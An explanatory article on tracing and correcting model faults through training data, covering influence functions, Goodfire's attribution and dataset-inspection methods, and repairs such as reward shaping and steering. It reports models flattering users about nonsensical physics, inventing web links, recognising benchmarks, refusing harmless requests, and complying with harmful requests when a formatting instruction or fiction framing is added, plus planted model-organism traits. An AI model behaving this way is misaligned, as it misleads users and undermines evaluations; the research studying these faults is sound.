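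*InfFeed* (2024) also uses influence functions, to pick out automatically labelled examples that annotators should check. Software can do some of the reweighting too, once a person has chosen a set of target texts. Liu and colleagues used dattri-LLM during fine-tuning to compare each training example with such texts and ignore the less helpful half of every batch. For a small Llama model, this lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.31 to 5.11 on the target task of summarising conversations.

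### HILDIF: rating the influential examples

*HILDIF* (Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) tested whether human ratings of influential examples improve a model. Its BERT classifier decided whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained for this task often learn the shortcut of answering "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. "The cook thanked the waiter" has the same words as "The waiter thanked the cook", but does not follow from it. The HANS test set contains three kinds of second sentence that can mislead a model using this shortcut: those that reuse words from the first sentence in any order, those that copy an unbroken run of its words, and those that copy a complete grammatical unit from it.

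The procedure had four steps:

1. The researchers chose five validation examples that contained a shortcut.
2. For each, the software found the 10 or 20 training examples that would most reduce the model's error if they counted for more.
3. A person rated from 1 to 5 how similar each training example was to the validation example, meaning whether both involved the same shortcut.
4. The software made ten paraphrases of the training example for every point in the rating, kept the original label and fine-tuned the model on them.

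The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the right answer was "no". Each result used 20 influential examples. Without ratings, every example counted as a 5.

| Version | Shared words | Run of words | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.0 | 1.3 | 5.7 |
| Chosen examples, no ratings | 3.8 | 4.0 | 32.3 |
| Chosen examples, with ratings | 20.8 | 18.8 | 41.6 |
| Random examples, no ratings | 2.4 | 3.9 | 17.0 |
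| Random examples, with ratings | 2.1 | 4.2 | 19.2 |

The ratings helped considerably when the researchers chose the five starting examples, but hardly at all when the examples were random. Many of the random examples contained no relevant shortcut, so the person had nothing useful to compare. The gain did not come from extra data, since the version without ratings trained on at least as many paraphrases.

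Guessing would get 50% of these answers right, so the repaired model was still very poor. It also lost some accuracy where the right answer was "yes". Averaged over both answers and all three forms, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 60.7%, compared with 55.6% with the chosen examples but no ratings. These figures are averages over three training runs, but all the ratings came from one expert who knew which shortcuts to look for. A person without this knowledge may do no better than the software.

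Developers can also fine-tune a model directly on influential examples, without human feedback. *FastIF*, which introduced the software HILDIF uses for its influence scores, reports a 2.5% gain on HANS from this method. Zylberajch and colleagues found no gain when they tried it with five random starting examples.

### Ranking preference pairs by a change in behaviour

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) applies data attribution to preference training, starting from an unplanted fault. Ai2 publishes its 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model both before and after DPO. Before DPO, the model refuses a request to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refuses unless the request ends with a formatting instruction such as "(no more than 50 words)". With that instruction, it complied in 95% of attempts.

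To find the preference pairs responsible, the researchers collected 150 prompts with this effect. For each prompt, they ran both models' responses through the earlier model, averaged the activations over each response and subtracted the refusal's average from the harmful answer's. They then averaged the 150 differences to get a direction for the change in behaviour. Goodfire calls this direction a probe, although it isn't a trained classifier. Steering the earlier model with it made the model comply with harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but barely changed its answers to those without one.

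Each training pair gets a direction of its own, the activations for the preferred response minus those for the rejected one. The software ranks the pairs by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two directions that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

If the behaviour's direction is (1, 0) and a pair's direction is (3, 4), the similarity is 3 / (1 × 5) = 0.6. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses would change the similarity to −0.6. In the real data, the five highest scores were between 0.57 and 0.59. In all five pairs, the preferred response complied with an offensive or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

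The researchers then changed the data, repeated DPO from the earlier model and counted harmful responses to 120 prompts from real conversations.

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Fall in harmful responses | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the preferred and rejected responses in the top 30,000 | 78% | The same, and slightly worse at mathematics |
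| Remove all pairs with responses from four of the 20 models that wrote the data | 84% | No significant change in mathematics |

That swapping worked suggests that many of the labels were wrong. GPT-4o had chosen the preferred responses by grading them against a rubric. The 84% comes from a variant of the method that compares each pair with each of the 150 differences separately. Other rankings gave different sets of four models.

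Goodfire compared its ranking with GPT-5-mini's ratings of how toxic each response was and with LESS, a gradient method related to TracIn. Goodfire's ranking worked best when removing 30,000 pairs, but both alternatives did better when removing the smallest number tested. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with Goodfire's method, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for GPT-5-mini.

The $30 doesn't include the cost of finding the 150 prompts. To find them, the researchers generated 8,000 prompts and had GPT-5-mini score 100 responses to each prompt from each model with the formatting instruction and another 100 without it, or 3.2 million responses in all. The gradient method relied on the same 150 prompts, but the toxicity ratings didn't. The saving over GPT-5-mini may therefore disappear when correcting a single fault.

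People decided what to do with the top of the ranking as a whole and did not review the 30,000 pairs. A reviewer might have kept some of them, such as one of the highest-ranked pairs, which rewards a poem mocking a public figure's appearance that some developers would allow. Goodfire has since used related methods to predict the effects of a preference dataset before training.

### When removing the examples does not help

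Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried variants of Goodfire's method, EK-FAC, trained probes and a language model as judge on seven behaviours of OLMo 3 7B. They fine-tuned the model on about 25,000 examples, removed the 10% or 25% that each method ranked highest, and retrained. For most behaviours, filtering worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples told users that their feelings were "valid", yet the model said so just as often when retrained without the top 10%. Deleting all the bold formatting from the training data did not reduce bold text in the model's answers.

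The methods worked when the cause was distinct. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 harmless conversations with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment just as insecure code does. They then removed half of the mixture.

| How they chose what to remove | Share of the risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
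| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences, after Goodfire | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Trained probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

They argue that the model had already acquired most of the seven behaviours in earlier training, as part of acting like an assistant, and that almost any fine-tuning brings them out. Training on coding problems alone produced most of them. Only refusal responded to filtering. This fits Goodfire's result, since the fault in OLMo 2 was also a change in when the model refuses. The experiments used a small sample of the data and trained only a small set of added weights, so full-scale training might behave differently. They still suggest that developers should compare any targeted deletion with a random one of the same size. That adds another training run, and Rosser and Lee found that retraining cost more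 than all the attribution methods.

### Access to the training data

All of these methods need the training data, and some also need checkpoints. Goodfire could trace the fault in OLMo 2 because Ai2 had released the preference pairs and the models from before and after DPO. OLMoTrace could work for any model, but only a provider with the full training data can set it up. People who use a closed chatbot cannot search its training data or retrain it. With open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, the restaurant's engineers could trace an answer to the five thousand reviews they supplied, but not to the data the model was trained on before that.

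## Goodfire's inspection of a preference dataset before training

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) inspect a preference dataset before a model trains on it. They run the dataset through the model and look for features that are more active in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones. They expect training to strengthen these features. A developer who doesn't like the prediction can change the data or the training method before training starts. Goodfire's ranking of preference pairs instead starts from a fault in a trained model and works backwards to the pairs responsible.

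The authors work at Goodfire, which sells a product that includes the method. Goodfire published *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account for prospective customers, alongside the paper in June 2026. The method takes its name from that account.

The method assumes that a model learns little that is entirely new at this stage. In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says that most of a model's knowledge comes from its earlier training on large amounts of text, and that later training mostly makes rare behaviours more common. He acknowledges that researchers still debate this. If he is right, the features that are active while the model processes a response are a good guide to what training on that response will reinforce.

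### Silico

Goodfire's product, Silico, is a research assistant for people who train models. A customer asks a question about a model, and AI agents plan experiments, run them and report the results. One of its uses is checking a preference dataset.

In May 2026, Goodfire's product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, offered access only on request. The full launch followed that summer, at $1,000 a month per seat. The price includes credits for roughly five to ten autonomous experiments a week, and customers can also spend the credits on graphics processors. Customers who connect their own processors pay nothing extra for computing. At launch, Goodfire charged half price for the first two months and announced grants for researchers in AI safety and the life sciences. Verdantix, a research firm, lists a Mac application for individuals and a version that companies can install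 on their own infrastructure.

OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (November 2026).

### Grouping the features and the pairs

Bhalla and colleagues tested the method on Dolci, the open preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs that Ai2 built for OLMo 3. Rules and AI judges chose most of the preferred responses, so whoever inspects the data may be the first person to read a given pair.

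The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's 2.15 million ordinary instruction examples, stopped before preference training, and trained a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features on the resulting model's activations. The paper's main text gives the autoencoder's position as layer 24, but the appendix gives layer 20, and the two also list different training texts. The autoencoder accounted for 83% of the variation in the activations on the Dolci pairs, so the analysis misses the rest.

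The researchers built two views of the data. The dataset-wide view starts from the features in the responses:

1. The software groups features that tend to be active in the same texts, because an autoencoder often splits one behaviour over several features. This gave 814 feature clusters, including one for discussions of Judaism and Christianity.
2. It groups the pairs by which features are active in either response, ignoring which response is the preferred one. This gave 512 data clusters, with a median of 401 pairs each.
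3. For every pair, it scores how far each feature cluster leans towards the preferred response.
4. It compares the average score inside a data cluster with the average outside it.

The second step has to group the pairs without using the preference labels, or the test would be circular. If the software grouped pairs in which the preferred response was a refusal, it would necessarily find that refusals were preferred in that group. Grouping by topic instead puts two pairs about graphic violence together, even if the preferred response is a refusal in one and a detailed description in the other. The software can then measure which kind of response is preferred more often.

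### Calculating the difference

Suppose the restaurant has its own preference pairs, each with two replies to a customer, and ten features form a cluster for apologies. A feature counts as present in a reply if it is active on more than 1% of the reply's tokens. In one pair, four of the ten features are present only in the preferred reply, one is present only in the rejected reply, and the other five are present in both replies or in neither. The score for that pair is (4 − 1) / 10 = 0.3.

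The software averages these scores and subtracts:

Δ = average inside the data cluster − average outside it

If the average is 0.30 for pairs about cold food and 0.05 for all the others, Δ is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. The preference for apologies is stronger when the customer complains about cold food than elsewhere.

Subtracting the outside average removes tendencies that run through the whole dataset. For example, preferred responses may be longer, which gives most features more chances to appear in them. But the subtraction also makes Δ relative. Averages of −0.05 inside and −0.30 outside also give 0.25, even though the rejected responses apologise more in both groups. A user therefore needs to check the averages or read some pairs before concluding that training will produce more apologies.

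The 512 data clusters and 814 feature clusters form more than 400,000 combinations, and some will show a large difference by chance. To check for this, the software splits the pairs into odd and even rows and recalculates Δ in each half. A combination passes if both results have the same sign, so 0.28 and 0.22 would pass, but 0.30 and −0.05 would not.

This check is fairly weak by itself, since pure noise would pass it about half the time. The paper therefore ranks combinations by the smaller of the two results (0.22 here), so a combination needs a sizeable difference in both halves to appear near the top. Splitting by row number also offers little protection against repetition, because hundreds of pairs generated from one template would be spread across both halves.

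### Starting from the prompt

The dataset-wide view can show that preferred responses contain more refusals in part of the data, but the developer also needs to know what the users asked for. Developers usually want a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but it becomes less useful if it refuses harmless requests for advice.

The second view therefore starts from the prompts. The software groups features that are active in the same prompts, and separately groups features that rise or fall together between the rejected and the preferred response. For each prompt cluster, it selects the pairs whose prompts express the cluster most strongly, then compares the shift from rejected to preferred response in those pairs with the shift in all other pairs. This produces a hypothesis such as "when customers ask about allergies, the preferred reply contains more links".

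### What a person sees and decides

Goodfire has put the Dolci results in a public web explorer. Two maps on the left show the data and the features as points. Clicking a point opens a panel with details of that cluster, and a badge shows whether its features tend to appear in the preferred responses, the rejected ones, both or neither. GPT-5-mini wrote the clusters' labels from samples of their contents. The calculations don't use the labels, so a bad label can mislead the reader but doesn't affect the ranking.

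Most users will probably begin with the list of strongest combinations. By default, it leaves out very small clusters and any combination that fails the split-half check. Each entry has an effect size, the difference divided by the spread of the scores. An effect size of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. In the dataset-wide view, the default ranking gives less weight to clusters that lean one way on nearly everything, since a few of them could otherwise fill the top of the list.

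The person then reads the pairs. In one of the paper's examples, the selected prompt cluster contains requests for taboo and illicit fiction, and the panel lists the features that the preferred responses to those requests gain or lose most. The software has no information about which shifts the developer wants, so somebody has to judge whether the label fits the examples, whether the preferred responses are worse, and whether the problem is serious enough to act on.

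The explorer's instructions cover browsing, filtering and ranking, but describe no way to relabel or delete a pair. A developer who finds a bad cluster has to change the data or the loss outside the explorer and then train the model. Goodfire says Silico's agents can also write more training data in response to a finding.

### How well the predictions matched

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci with DPO. They generated responses to the dataset's prompts using the model before and after training, then ran both sets of responses through the autoencoder. This gave them an observed change for each feature cluster to compare with the predicted one.

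Goodfire reports an R² of 0.9 for the dataset-wide view and 0.58 for the view tied to particular prompts. R² is the share of the variation in the observed changes that the predictions account for.

The R² of 0.9 is high, but it covers only behaviours that the autoencoder's features capture, because the researchers used the same autoencoder to measure both the prediction and the outcome. The prompts came from the training data, so it is unclear how well the predictions hold for unfamiliar requests. The dataset-wide view mostly showed formatting, standard refusal phrases and the usual tone of an assistant. A developer could predict some of these changes more simply, for instance by counting bold text in the preferred and rejected responses.

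Goodfire argues that its method is better than having a language model read the dataset, because the language model would have to guess what training will teach, whereas features can be measured directly. The company's post reports no test comparing the two methods. Balsam says Goodfire has replicated the results on Kimi and GLM, two far larger open models, but gives no figures in the interview.

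### Why rare clusters are harder

The prompt clusters often cover only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that such a cluster may be too rare to change the model noticeably. In a related experiment on the same dataset, they trained in batches of 128 pairs. At that size, a cluster of 260 pairs contributes one pair to roughly every eighth batch, while all the other pairs also change the weights. The prediction can therefore be right about what the 260 pairs reward but wrong about how the trained model behaves.

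Small clusters are also harder to measure. The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.03 for 260 pairs and 0.003 for 26,000. A true difference of 0.03 would be obvious in the larger cluster but hard to distinguish from noise in the smaller one.

This matters because the faults developers are least likely to test for tend to be rare. Developers already test for refusals and excessive formatting.

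### What the researchers found in Dolci

The dataset-wide view produced the most serious finding, that some pairs reward the model for complying with harmful requests, often when the user presents them as fiction. In one pair, the user describes a world without ethics and tells the model to play a rogue AI that has to find a drug dealer. The preferred response plays along and the rejected one refuses.

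The trained model showed the same fault. When asked to help with a thriller in which a character illegally converts a pistol to automatic fire, the model declined and suggested something else before DPO, but tried to comply after it. On standard tests, preference training made models of several sizes more likely to answer harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones, so the data seem to have discouraged refusals in general. The same happened with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers trained on Tulu 3, an earlier preference dataset from Ai2.

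The view tied to prompts turned up narrower behaviours:

- **Invented links.** When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, the trained model gave many more web links than before. The researchers checked them by hand and found that almost none were real.
- **Flattery about physics.** The trained model praised users who sent it nonsensical or pseudo-profound ideas about physics, where the earlier model had responded neutrally. General tests of flattery showed hardly any change, so a developer relying on them would have missed this.
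- **Fan fiction.** In one cluster, users ask for stories in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The preferred responses describe the scene in detail and the rejected ones politely decline. The trained model wrote such stories enthusiastically.
- **Recognising tests.** The trained model was better at naming the benchmark that a question came from. If it has learned details of a benchmark, its score there says less about its ability.

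All four behaviours became more common after DPO. The fan fiction best shows the method's value, because nobody would have written a test for it. However, the researchers found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the data for the earlier fine-tuning stage, so the preference pairs were probably not the only source of the fan fiction.

Bhalla and colleagues chose these cases as some of the most interesting and egregious, so the cases show that the method can find real faults, but not how many it misses or what proportion of highly ranked clusters are false alarms. The harmful-request cluster was less surprising than the others. According to Ai2 (2026), researchers already knew to test for that regression, and Goodfire's contribution was to trace part of it to individual pairs. Goodfire also tried to stop the model from learning these behaviours, with mixed success.

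### What the open data made possible

Ai2 says the experiments depended on four things it had published. The first was the preference pairs, with both responses. Without the rejected responses there would be nothing to subtract, and a user who clicked on a cluster would have nothing to read. The second was the intermediate checkpoints, which for OLMo include a model from just before preference training. The third was the training recipe, and the fourth was OLMES, a standard set of tests for measuring whether a change had harmed the model's general abilities.

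Leon Bergen, one of the paper's main authors, told Ai2 that the researchers could change one part of the process and compare the result with the official OLMo models, so they didn't have to guess which part had caused an effect. With only the finished model, they could have seen that it complied with harmful requests, but not whether preference training was the cause.

A company that trains its own model already has all this material and can use the method privately. The restaurant's engineers could also use it if they started from an open model, wrote their own preference pairs and had a sparse autoencoder for that model. Goodfire trained its autoencoder on 750 million tokens, so for a small dataset it may be quicker to run the preference training and look at the results.

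### Whether planted behaviours are a fair test

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in Dolci, so Goodfire had to plant some to count how many its inspection missed. The researchers rewrote about 5% of the fine-tuning responses to include the word "goblin", and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with new ones in which the preferred response mentioned goblins and the rejected one did not. About half of the resulting model's responses to unrelated tasks mentioned goblins. The researchers repeated the experiment with cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and a reluctance to take sides.

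Goodfire says that its pipeline both identified the goblins and removed their effect. According to the paper, however, the researchers began by having a language model write matching answers with and without goblins, and used these to calculate a direction for the behaviour. They knew what they were looking for, so the experiment tests the removal much more than the search. The planted pairs were also unusually easy to detect. There were 13,680, around fifty times as many as in a typical prompt cluster. A language model had written each pair specifically to differ in the planted trait, whereas real preference pairs differ in many ways at once.

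Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) give a more general reason for caution in *The Model Organism Lottery*. A *model organism* is a model that researchers train to have an odd behaviour so they can test whether interpretability methods detect it. Szablewski and colleagues made 61 of them from two small models with about a billion parameters each. The behaviours were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the military came up.

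The researchers used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that, for each behaviour, nearly all the models showed it about equally often. The behaviour was still much easier to detect in some models than in others. An AI investigator that had not been told the behaviour identified it 41.1% of the time on average when it used an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. When the researchers had mixed the behaviour into OLMo's own preference data, which is closer to how a real fault arises, the average was 10.8%. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

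These figures do not transfer directly to Goodfire's method. Szablewski and colleagues examined finished models, mostly using prompts unrelated to the planted behaviour, while Goodfire examines the training pairs, where the goblins are visible to anyone who opens the right cluster. Goodfire also mixed its goblins into a real preference dataset, which is the more realistic way to plant them.

The warning against generalising from one way of planting a behaviour does transfer. The submarine habit was harder to detect when the researchers taught it with text written by a language model than when they used existing text. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data, which they had expected to hide a behaviour, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, detection became clearly harder in two, clearly easier in two and stayed about the same in four. These results come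 from small models and three harmless behaviours, so they may differ for models as large as those Goodfire's customers train.

Researchers could test predictive data debugging more rigorously by planting several behaviours in the dataset using different methods, each in about 0.1% of the pairs, and giving the dataset to people who don't know what the behaviours are. They could then measure how many of the behaviours people missed and how many harmless clusters they flagged by mistake, two error rates that can't be calculated from the Dolci findings.

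## Changing what preference training rewards

Deleting every preference pair that teaches something unwanted would also delete whatever else those pairs teach. Suppose the restaurant's engineers have pairs of replies to customers, and the preferred replies usually solve the customer's problem but also tend to be flattering. The engineers want a model that solves problems without the flattery. Bhalla and colleagues found several such faults by inspecting the Dolci dataset and tested four ways to keep a model from learning them. All four act during training, so they correct the model's weights.

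### The four repairs

*Data filtering* removes pairs of replies in which flattery best explains why one was preferred. A more selective version keeps these pairs and leaves out only the flattering words.

*Inoculation prompting* asks for the unwanted trait in the training prompts, with an instruction such as "Flatter the customer". The flattery in the preferred reply then follows from the instruction, so the model is less likely to learn flattery as a general habit. Engineers remove the instruction when they deploy the model.

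*Activation steering* does much the same inside the network. During training, engineers add the direction for flattery to the activations, and they remove it afterwards. The added direction already makes flattering replies more likely, so the weights need to change less to produce them.

*Reward shaping* subtracts a score for the concept from the reward:

r′ = r − λs

The score s can come from a probe, a sparse autoencoder feature or a direction in the activations, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose a flattering reply has a reward of 2.0 and a concept score of 1, and a plain reply has a reward of 1.5 and a score of 0. With λ = 0.8, the rewards become 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2 and 1.5 − 0 = 1.5, so the plain reply now has the higher reward. A negative λ raises the reward for the concept above what the data alone would give.

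The effect on the finished model follows from a standard result. If training maximises the reward while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting point, the best possible model satisfies

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

If β = 1 and the two replies start out equally likely, the flattering one ends up about 1.65 (e^0.5) times as likely as the plain one. After the subtraction, it is about 0.74 (e^−0.3) times as likely.

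DPO has no separate reward to subtract from. It infers the reward from how much more likely a response has become since training began, and widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected response. Bhalla and colleagues therefore add the concept scores to that gap:

loss = −ln σ(m + λ(s₊ − s₋))

Here m is the gap, s₊ and s₋ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and σ turns a number into a probability, as in logistic regression. At the start of training, m is 0. Without the extra term, σ(0) = 0.5, so the pair pushes the model with a strength of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If only the preferred response is flattering, the extra term is 0.8 and σ(0.8) = 0.69, so the strength falls to 1 − 0.69 = 0.31.

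A single pair therefore still favours the flattering reply, but less strongly. The order reverses only over many similar pairs in which flattery wins some of the time. With rewards of 2.0 and 1.5, flattery wins 62% of the comparisons, and training settles at a gap of 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, the same as 1.2 − 1.5.

All of this assumes that the reward is a sum of separate parts, one per concept. If flattery and helpfulness mostly occur together, subtracting the reward for one also removes some of the reward for the other.

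### Planted traits

The repairs worked best on traits the researchers had planted, such as mentioning goblins or writing very formally. Inoculation prompting, steering and reward shaping all reduced these traits substantially. When a user asked for the lung disease sarcoidosis to be explained to a five-year-old, the untreated model described goblins having a party in the lungs, while the model trained with reward shaping described clumps of cells.

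Filtering out individual words was less reliable. It works better for mentions of goblins, which depend on one word, than for formality, which is spread over a whole answer. Bhalla and colleagues did not test removing whole pairs here because deleting the planted pairs would have restored the original dataset.

These were favourable conditions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the planted answers and the examples used to find each trait's direction, and the directions detected the traits in new answers almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 0.96 or higher. A direction is unlikely to detect a fault that nobody planted as accurately.

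### Fixing one formatting habit changes the others

Preference training on Dolci also makes the model use more bold text, emojis, horizontal rules, tables and dashes. A text search can count these, so the results do not depend on another model's judgement. Bhalla and colleagues targeted one habit at a time and measured *recovery*, the share of the increase that the repair undid. If bold text appeared in 20% of answers before DPO and 60% after it, a repair that brought it down to 30% would undo 30 of the 40 added percentage points, a recovery of 75%.

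Filtering words and reward shaping generally did best and reduced accuracy on other tasks only slightly, though the results varied a lot with the tool that supplied the concept score. Every method also changed habits it did not target. For example, a linear probe trained to detect bold text behaved more like a general formatting detector, so removing the words it flagged also reduced tables and emojis. The comparison of methods includes untargeted habits in its averages, so it counts some of these unintended changes as success.

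Sparse autoencoder features affected the other habits less, but they also reduced the targeted habit less. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder splits bold text into several features, perhaps one for web pages and another for scientific documents. They used only one feature per habit, which would have missed the rest. A developer who wants fewer emojis but just as many tables would have to choose between a method that also affects tables and one that removes too few emojis.

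### Refusals in four models

The most extensive test concerned the harmful requests that models learn to answer from Dolci and the older Tulu 3 dataset. To find a direction for refusal, Bhalla and colleagues took the model before preference training and subtracted its average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. Before DPO, they scored every response in the dataset along that direction and saved the scores. They used negative values of λ because they wanted more refusals.

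Each cell in the table gives the percentage of the model's responses in safety tests that were harmful and the percentage of harmless requests it answered. The 70-billion-parameter model was trained on Tulu 3, and the others were trained on Dolci.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 15.7 / 88.8 | 12.0 / 89.6 | 9.0 / 90.0 | 7.4 / 88.4 |
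| Ordinary DPO | 21.7 / 98.8 | 13.2 / 98.0 | 14.3 / 100 | 19.7 / 97.6 |
| DPO without 5% of the pairs | 15.6 / 96.0 | 5.8 / 93.2 | 5.1 / 97.6 | 5.0 / 94.0 |
| DPO with steering | 5.9 / 82.0 | 9.4 / 91.6 | 11.6 / 99.6 | 17.9 / 98.4 |
| DPO with reward shaping | 4.0 / 84.4 | 1.4 / 80.4 | 3.4 / 96.4 | 0.3 / 85.6 |

Reward shaping reduced harmful responses the most in all four models, and average accuracy on 17 reasoning tasks stayed within about one percentage point of ordinary DPO. It can reduce harmful responses more than filtering because filtering only removes examples that teach bad behaviour, while a strongly negative λ also gives more weight to the refusals in the data. The developer can adjust λ to choose how cautious the model is.

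The second percentage in each cell shows that, with reward shaping, three of the four models answered fewer harmless requests than before preference training. Bhalla and colleagues say that reward shaping came closest to the pattern they wanted, with more refusals of harmful requests and few of harmless ones. On these figures, filtering came at least as close. Dropping the 5% of pairs with the clearest preference for compliance over refusal left every model better on both measures than before DPO, although the smallest Llama's gain on harmful requests was negligible.

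According to Goodfire's own summary, training on the debugged data improves safety and performance. Performance here means benchmark scores, which would not reveal that a chatbot refuses to answer customers' harmless questions.

For the two smaller models, the researchers tried up to 12 settings of each method and reported the best, which probably inflates the results somewhat. They left inoculation prompting out of the table because it gave no consistent improvement.

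### Why steering weakened its own direction

Steering was the least consistent method, and the researchers looked into why. To make the model refuse more, they had steered its activations away from refusal while it trained on a small share of the preferred responses. They expected that the model would have to develop a stronger tendency to refuse to produce the refusals among those responses, and that this tendency would remain once the steering was removed.

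The researchers tested how training had changed the models internally by steering the finished models at various strengths and measuring how often each one refused. Models trained with ordinary DPO, filtering or reward shaping reacted much as the original model did. The model trained with steering had become less responsive to steering towards compliance, the direction used during its training. The researchers then recalculated the refusal direction from the trained model, in case it had only rotated, and found that the effect was smaller but still present.

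Bhalla and colleagues suspect that training offset the push in an unintended way. Suppose the push lowers some internal refusal score by 10. Training can offset this by raising the score by 10, as the researchers intended. It can also make the later layers a tenth as sensitive to the direction, so that the push lowers the score by only 1. Either change reduces the loss, but the second makes the model no more likely to refuse and gives the researchers a weaker steering tool.

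*Preventative steering*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025), avoids this conflict. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how it works. Software takes a description of a character trait, such as flattery, and collects responses with and without the trait. The difference between their average activations is the persona vector. Developers can subtract this vector from a finished model's activations to correct it at inference, but preventative steering adds it during fine-tuning. The vector then shifts the activations toward flattery, so the weights don't have to change in that direction to fit flattering training data.

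The difference is whether the push agrees with the data. Preventative steering adds flattery while the data reward flattery. Bhalla and colleagues had pushed against refusal to strengthen it, but their data often rewarded not refusing. When they instead steered the *rejected* responses towards refusal, the push accounted for the refusals that the model was learning from the data to avoid. In the 70-billion-parameter model, harmful responses fell to 8.8%, compared with 17.9% under the original steering, and the model still answered 98.8% of harmless requests. The refusal direction also kept more of its effect.

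### Four behaviours tied to particular prompts

The repairs did much less for the narrow faults in Dolci. The table shows the best result for each, from tests of 100 prompts. The last column is the share of the increase under DPO that the repair undid.

| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | With the best repair | Undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the benchmark a question came from | 8% | 25% | 23% (reward shaping) | 12% |
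| Fan fiction about flatulence and dead fish, score | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 (keyword filter) | 7% |
| Invented links, total | 37 | 412 | 354 (filter for web addresses) | 15% |
| Praise for nonsensical physics, score | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 (reward shaping) | 44% |

Only the fall in invented links was statistically significant, and it still left more than nine times as many links as before DPO. The inspection method had revealed the links, but reducing their number needed no interpretability tool. The researchers searched the preferred responses for web addresses and removed 9,732 pairs, or 3.75% of the data. Reward shaping made almost no difference, giving between 399 and 429 links depending on its strength.

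Bhalla and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that these behaviours combine a kind of prompt with a kind of response. Praise for bad physics, for example, involves both physics and praise, and the dataset contains little other flattery from which to learn a separate direction. When they also tried to reduce flattery in general, stronger reward shaping only brought it back to roughly its level before DPO, which was already high, and then began to harm accuracy.

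To check this explanation, they used reward shaping to strengthen traits that the data express clearly. This could make the model playful, but it reasoned less accurately as the strength of the shaping, λ, increased. Average accuracy on the 17 reasoning tasks fell by 0.3 percentage points at λ = 1, by 3.3 at λ = 8 and by 10.7 at λ = 32, where the model could solve almost none of the logic puzzles.

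Limiting the change to the relevant pairs nearly eliminated this drawback. The researchers had a language model pick out about 6,400 pairs with creative writing, 2.4% of the dataset, and rewarded a poetic tone only in those. Accuracy stayed within a point of ordinary DPO even at a strength of 64, and answers to other kinds of prompt hardly changed. The model's rating for creative writing rose by 40 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 56% of comparisons with the untreated model. The restaurant's engineers could similarly penalise flattery only in replies to complaints, if they have enough such pairs.

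### Using probes as the reward

Goodfire expects the invented links to need other fixes, such as rewriting the data or rewarding the model for correcting itself. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes the second approach, called reinforcement learning from feature rewards. The model writes new text during training, and probes score it.

The aim was to reduce *hallucinations*, statements that a model presents as fact but that are false or unsupported. Checking them usually requires a large model with web search, which is expensive to run on every answer. Prasad and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check a sample and trained small probes on the activations of Gemma 3 12B to imitate its verdicts. The questions came from a set of about 20,000 that call for long answers on subjects such as biology, law and history. Training then worked as follows:

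1. Gemma answers a question. One probe finds the factual claims in the answer, and another estimates which of them are false.
2. For each suspect claim, the software asks Gemma whether to keep, retract or correct it, and Gemma writes a response.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new text.
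4. The software multiplies this score by two others, for whether the text is readable and whether it is on topic, and uses the product as the reward.

The fourth step prevents the model from getting a high score with gibberish that happens to activate the probe. The researchers also set a target of 60 corrections for every 40 retractions, because retracting a claim is easier than correcting it.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of every 100 false claims the original model would have made, training removed 10 by changing the model's ordinary answers. The software removed another 35 by inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more careful. The corrections themselves resolved 13 more.

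Only the first 10 points of the reduction come from the changed weights alone, so someone who downloads the trained model without the probes gets only those. The other 48 require the probes to run alongside the model, and the software also generated 32 candidate corrections for each suspect claim and kept the best. The original Gemma achieved a reduction of around 31% with the same probes and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning.

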